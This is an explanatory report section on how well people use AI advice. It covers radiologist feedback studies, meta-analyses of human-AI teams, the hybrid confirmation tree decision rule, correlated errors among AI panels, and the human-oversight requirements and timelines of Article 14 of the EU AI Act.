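In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave eight radiologists feedback on how well they had used an AI that looks for prostate cancer in MRI scans. In the first study, each radiologist judged 75 cases, saw the AI's prediction for each and then made a final decision. Biopsies had established the right answers.

At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw a page of results from the first study. It gave their accuracy with and without the AI, the AI's own accuracy, and how often changing their minds had helped or hurt. To make sure they had read the page, the researchers asked each radiologist to report one of the figures. The radiologists then judged 100 cases, 50 of them repeated from the first study, with the AI's verdict visible from the start.

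| Accuracy | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 75 cases | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second study, 100 cases | – | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| Shared cases, before feedback | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Shared cases, after feedback | – | 64.7% | 70.0% |

Radiologists using AI did better than radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone, although the gap between 66.2% and 69.3% in the first study was not statistically significant. Feedback did not reliably change their accuracy on the shared cases.

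The radiologists mainly erred by relying on the AI too little, which left too many of their wrong answers uncorrected. In the first study, they initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 cases and switched to its answer on fewer than 5. The published averages imply that they switched in roughly 25% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 13% of those where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

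Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's slightly more often in the second study, which added feedback, than in the first (78.4% against 75.5%). The experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the second study also used different cases and showed radiologists the AI's verdict before they had given an answer of their own.

The page of results was also weak evidence that the AI deserved more trust. In the first study, the AI was right on 52 cases and the average radiologist on 47, so the AI was right in about 14 of their 23 disagreements and the radiologist in 9. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time. A radiologist who saw these results could reasonably carry on as before.

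People also can't learn from totals which of the AI's answers to reject. Feedback on each answer at least gives them a chance to notice what the wrong answers have in common. Together with pay, such feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective.

Chen and colleagues had more success when they combined the final decisions of all eight radiologists by majority vote. In the first study, the vote was right on 55 of the 75 cases and the AI alone on 52. In the second, the vote was right on 75 of 100 and the AI on 76. A three-case lead in one study is too small to conclude that such a vote beats the AI. But the vote was more accurate than the average radiologist with AI in both studies, which suggests that separate judgements may be more useful than a second person watching the same screen.

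### How many cases it takes to judge an adviser

Suppose a user knows that an AI adviser is right either 70% or 80% of the time, and both are equally likely. She checks a number of its answers against the truth and concludes that its accuracy is 80% if more than about 75% of them are right. The table shows how often she would reach the right conclusion.

| Cases checked | Chance of classifying the adviser correctly |
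|---|---|
| 20 | 70% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 200 | 95% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so 20 cases help but still leave a lot of doubt. Few people will check 200 answers from each chatbot they use, and a company may replace the model before they finish.

Rare outcomes make the task much slower. Suppose one patient in a hundred has cancer, and a doctor wants to know whether an AI catches 70% or 80% of cancers. She needs about 200 patients with cancer, so she has to follow about 20,000 patients.

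Users may also learn outcomes late or never. If a radiologist and an AI both clear a man who has prostate cancer, he may not get a biopsy, and the radiologist may not learn of the mistake for years. If they disagree and she orders a biopsy, she finds out much sooner. Everyday feedback can reveal errors when advisers disagree but hide the errors they share. A user who acts on unanimous votes without checking them and investigates every split could come to think that unanimous votes are almost always right.

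Some outcomes are ambiguous even once they are known, such as later scans that showed no blood clot in patients whose radiologists had overridden the AI.

### What training for several systems would need to teach

Training for people who use several AI systems should probably cover the different ways a panel of systems can fail. The life-support experiments suggest that practice with one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. Trainees might therefore need to see a unanimous panel give a wrong answer, a majority outvote the one system that is right, and every system omit the same important fact. This approach would need to be tested with panels, because the trainees in those experiments used a single aid.

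Trainees would also need to learn that agreement between advisers may reflect shared errors. Explaining this might not be enough, since the earlier experiments on warnings about shared sources had mixed results. A practical exercise could show trainees 100 unanimous votes by three advisers, with the right answers. In the earlier model with an error correlation of 0.4, about 22 of these votes would be wrong, compared with about 7 if the advisers erred independently. The exercise should include a realistic proportion of wrong votes, because a set of mostly wrong votes could teach people to reject good advice.

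For numerical answers, training would teach people when to average the estimates. After each question, a trainer could show how far off the trainee's chosen estimate was, and how far off the average would have been. Some questions should include an estimate with an obvious unit error, or two plans that can't be mixed, so that trainees don't learn to average everything.

People need to know how accurate each system is on each type of case, because an overall figure can hide large differences. Suppose system A is right on 90% of contract questions and 60% of tax questions, while system B is right on 75% of both. If the questions are split evenly between the two types, both systems are right 75% of the time, but someone who uses A for contracts and B for tax would be right 82.5% of the time.

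These differences are larger than the one between 70% and 80%, so they take fewer cases to detect. About 65 contract questions and 100 tax questions would be enough by the same 95% standard. That is still more than most individuals will check, but a company or hospital could run both systems on old cases whose outcomes it knows and use the results in staff training.

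## When should a fixed rule combine the answers instead of a person?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that had measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. An organisation could instead choose a rule in advance for combining the answers, so that nobody has to decide case by case whether to trust the AI.

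### When people and AI do worse together

The average loss was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). People with AI still did much better than people without it (g = 0.64).

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
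| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, participants chose between fixed options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was reliable.

How well a person and an AI do together depends partly on which is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite three tasks that another team ran with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In one, classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

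The comparison is strict because the researchers identified the better party after seeing the results. An organisation that doesn't know whether its staff or its AI is better can't be sure of choosing correctly.

In an update covering generative AI, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. They again found that AI helped people (g = 0.53), but that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allow the comparison). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this finding is exploratory.

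AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the update. The researchers checked small samples themselves and had an agent from a different model family check more. They warn that agreement between this agent and the original ones doesn't show that their work was accurate, because models from different families may make similar errors.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier meta-analysis was too pessimistic about people. Only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. The average effect was g = 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No experiment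 had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. If feedback was the cause, a fixed rule should help most where people rarely find out whether they were right.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a simple rule for yes-or-no questions:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
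2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

Neither person sees the AI's answer before judging, so neither can defer to it. They need to be good at the task, but not at using advice.

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all of them err independently. The rule gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, or when just one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

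Accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

Suppose a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. If each person is right 65% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the first person and the AI are both right in 45.5% of cases. They disagree in 44% of cases, and the second person decides correctly in 65% of those, which adds 28.6% and brings the total to 74.1%. At that rate of disagreement, 100 cases take 144 human judgements.

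A majority vote of three people would be right 71.8% of the time. It would take about 246 judgements per 100 cases, even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed. The rule also beats this AI alone, but if people are right 65% of the time, an AI that is right more than about 78% of the time would do better alone.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to recorded judgements from six datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfake videos and one on whether offenders would be rearrested. The rule was more accurate than a three-person majority vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat majority votes of 15 people.

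The AI alone was even more accurate than the rule in every dataset. These results therefore support the rule mainly for organisations that want a person to approve every decision.

### Comparing the rule with AI advice

A second paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the rule with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and decides. It used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

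The advantage came from cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| Disagreements | Person with AI advice ended up right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who had seen the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person, who had no answer to defend, sided with the AI twice as often when it was right, but also more often when it was wrong. These percentages imply that in 100 cases, 34 of them disagreements, people with advice resolved about 17 or 18 of the disagreements correctly and the second person about 21. Always siding with the AI would also have resolved 21 correctly, so on average the second person had little advantage over that rule.

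When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than a person with advice. The rule was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The comparison also favours the rule because the rule used more labour. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the usual arrangement never did. The researchers simulated the rule from answers that people had given alone, so nobody had worked under it. Staff might take less care if they know that an AI and a colleague may catch their mistakes.

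How well the rule works depends heavily on the second person's ability. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people by how well they did without AI. When the first person was in the middle third and the second in the top third, the rule beat AI advice by 9.7 points. When the second person was in the bottom third, the rule did 3.3 points worse than AI advice. An organisation with a few excellent specialists should therefore save them for the disagreements.

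The rule was also more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three comparisons where it was less accurate came from a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and a second person's judgement was barely better than chance.

### Shared mistakes pass without review

If the first person and the AI are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they agree, so the second person never sees the case. The table compares two versions of the earlier example, one where the first person's errors and the AI's are independent and one where they have a correlation of 0.4. In both versions, the second person is right in 65% of the disagreements.

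| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45.5 | 54.2 |
| Both wrong, so the error passes | 10.5 | 19.2 |
| Disagree, so the second person decides | 44.0 | 26.5 |
| Second person decides wrongly | 15.4 | 9.3 |
| Right answers in total | 74.1 | 71.5 |

When errors are correlated, the second person has much less work, but almost twice as many wrong answers go unnoticed. A manager who saw only the workload might conclude that the system was improving. A low rate of disagreement can mean that both parties are accurate or that they make the same mistakes, and the manager can't tell which from the rate alone.

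In the ten datasets, when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person chose the AI's wrong answer more than half the time. This suggests that people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does.

### Rules for a panel of AI systems

An organisation with several AI systems can use their agreement to decide which cases a person should see. The following calculations assume three advisers that are each right 70% of the time, and use the crude model of shared errors described earlier, again with a correlation of 0.4. They illustrate the trade-offs and are not experimental results.

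Under a majority vote with human review of splits, a person decides the 38 of every 100 cases on which the advisers disagree. The advisers are unanimous on the other 62, so no one reviews those answers, and about 14 of them are wrong.

Review can also make the results worse. When the systems split, the majority is right 70% of the time, so a reviewer who ignores the vote and is right 65% of the time introduces more errors than she removes. Total errors rise from 25 without review to 27, whereas if she is right on 90% of the splits, total errors fall to 17. An organisation should therefore check how accurate its reviewers are on the cases it sends them, which may be harder than average.

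If a fixed rule weights each system's answers by its track record, nobody reviews individual cases, so nobody catches errors in the combined answer. To set the weights, people first have to check past answers, perhaps 200 for each system, and they have to repeat the check when a supplier changes its model.

When all three systems are equally accurate, they get equal weights and the result is an ordinary majority vote, with 25 errors per 100 cases. Weighting by accuracy helps when one system is clearly better than the others.

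In their paper on the hybrid confirmation tree, Berger and colleagues mention a way to weight judges who have no track record. Accurate judges tend to agree with one another, so those whose answers most resemble the rest can be given more weight. This would be risky with AI systems, because near copies of one model would resemble each other most and get the most weight.

An organisation can also check whether a random sample of the unanimous answers are correct. Auditing one in ten adds about six checks per 100 cases and corrects one or two errors, but leaves about 12 wrong unanimous answers uncorrected.

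The main benefit is an estimate of how many errors get through. Over 1,000 cases, the organisation would audit about 62 unanimous answers. It would expect about 14 of them to be wrong if the advisers share errors to this degree, but only four or five if they err independently. Even if all 62 were right, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%.

An audit needs a reliable standard, such as a biopsy or a later outcome. If an expert has to serve as the standard, she should judge the case before seeing the panel's answers, so that their agreement doesn't sway her.

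The table compares the rules per 100 cases. The last two columns differ in how often the person settling a disagreement or a split is right.

| Rule | Human judgements | Wrong answers that escape review | All errors, reviewer right 65% | All errors, reviewer right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 127 | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Vote of three AIs, weighted by record | 0, after setting the weights | 25 | 25 | 25 |
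| Vote of three AIs, person decides splits | 38 | 14 | 27 | 17 |
| The same, plus audits of one in ten unanimous votes | 44 | 12 | 25 | 16 |

A vote among the AI systems alone does about as well as the most careful alternative when the reviewers are ordinary, but sending split votes to excellent reviewers removes about a third of the errors. The figures for the hybrid confirmation tree assume that the first person is right 65% of the time, regardless of who settles the disagreements.

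### The case for keeping a person in charge

A fixed rule suits large sets of similar questions whose answers someone can eventually check. It is harder to defend when people are better at the task than the AI, because in the 2024 meta-analysis, people gained from having the final say in such cases.

A person may also have information the systems lack, such as the clinical history that the AI in the chest X-ray experiment didn't receive. If three AI systems recommend a drug but the patient has just told her doctor she is allergic to it, the doctor should ignore the vote.

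Whether to accept ten false alarms to catch one more cancer is a question of values rather than accuracy, and patients may answer it differently. A fixed rule can include a general answer. In the hybrid confirmation tree, for example, an organisation can set the AI to call a case positive on slight suspicion. At the extreme, the AI calls every case positive, and a patient gets the all-clear only if both people judge her healthy. But someone has to choose that setting, and it will not suit every patient.

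Fixed rules also have difficulty with unfamiliar cases, because the systems' past accuracy is a poor guide to them. A panel of AI systems tested on adults may agree on a wrong answer about a child. A person might notice that the case is unusual, while a rule based on agreement would treat it as easy and accept the answer.

Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can ask a doctor to explain it.

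These arguments assume that the person in charge exercises judgement. A reviewer who approves everything the AI suggests is applying a fixed rule, "follow the AI", that nobody chose and whose errors nobody has measured. Her approval looks the same in the records whether she studied the case or just clicked a button. If she just clicked, her approval may do nothing except make her the person who gets blamed.

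A high rate of overrides doesn't prove good oversight, since most overrides in the car-price experiment were mistakes. One way to find out what a reviewer contributes is to include some cases with known answers and compare how often she rejects wrong AI answers with how often she rejects right ones.

Organisations can also make a rule the default and let a person override it when she can name a relevant fact that the systems lacked. If they record the reasons and outcomes, they can learn whether these exceptions improve on the rule.

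### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Suppliers must provide such a system so that its overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* calls automation bias. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override it in any particular situation.

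Article 14 doesn't require a person to make every decision from scratch, and it doesn't mention agreement among several systems. A fixed rule could be compatible with it if the overseers can still step in.

The requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The hybrid confirmation tree would not meet the two-person requirement, because it accepts a match once one person and the AI agree.

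Teaching people about automation bias may be a weak safeguard, since Skitka's crews still followed many false directives after learning about it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital can cause over-reliance by giving a radiologist too little time to check an AI's output, even if the supplier has informed her well about the risk.

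The duty does not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the postponement as the amendment's most consequential change. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification or recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the EU's product-safety laws.

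The rules apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If such systems are intended for use by public authorities, their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.
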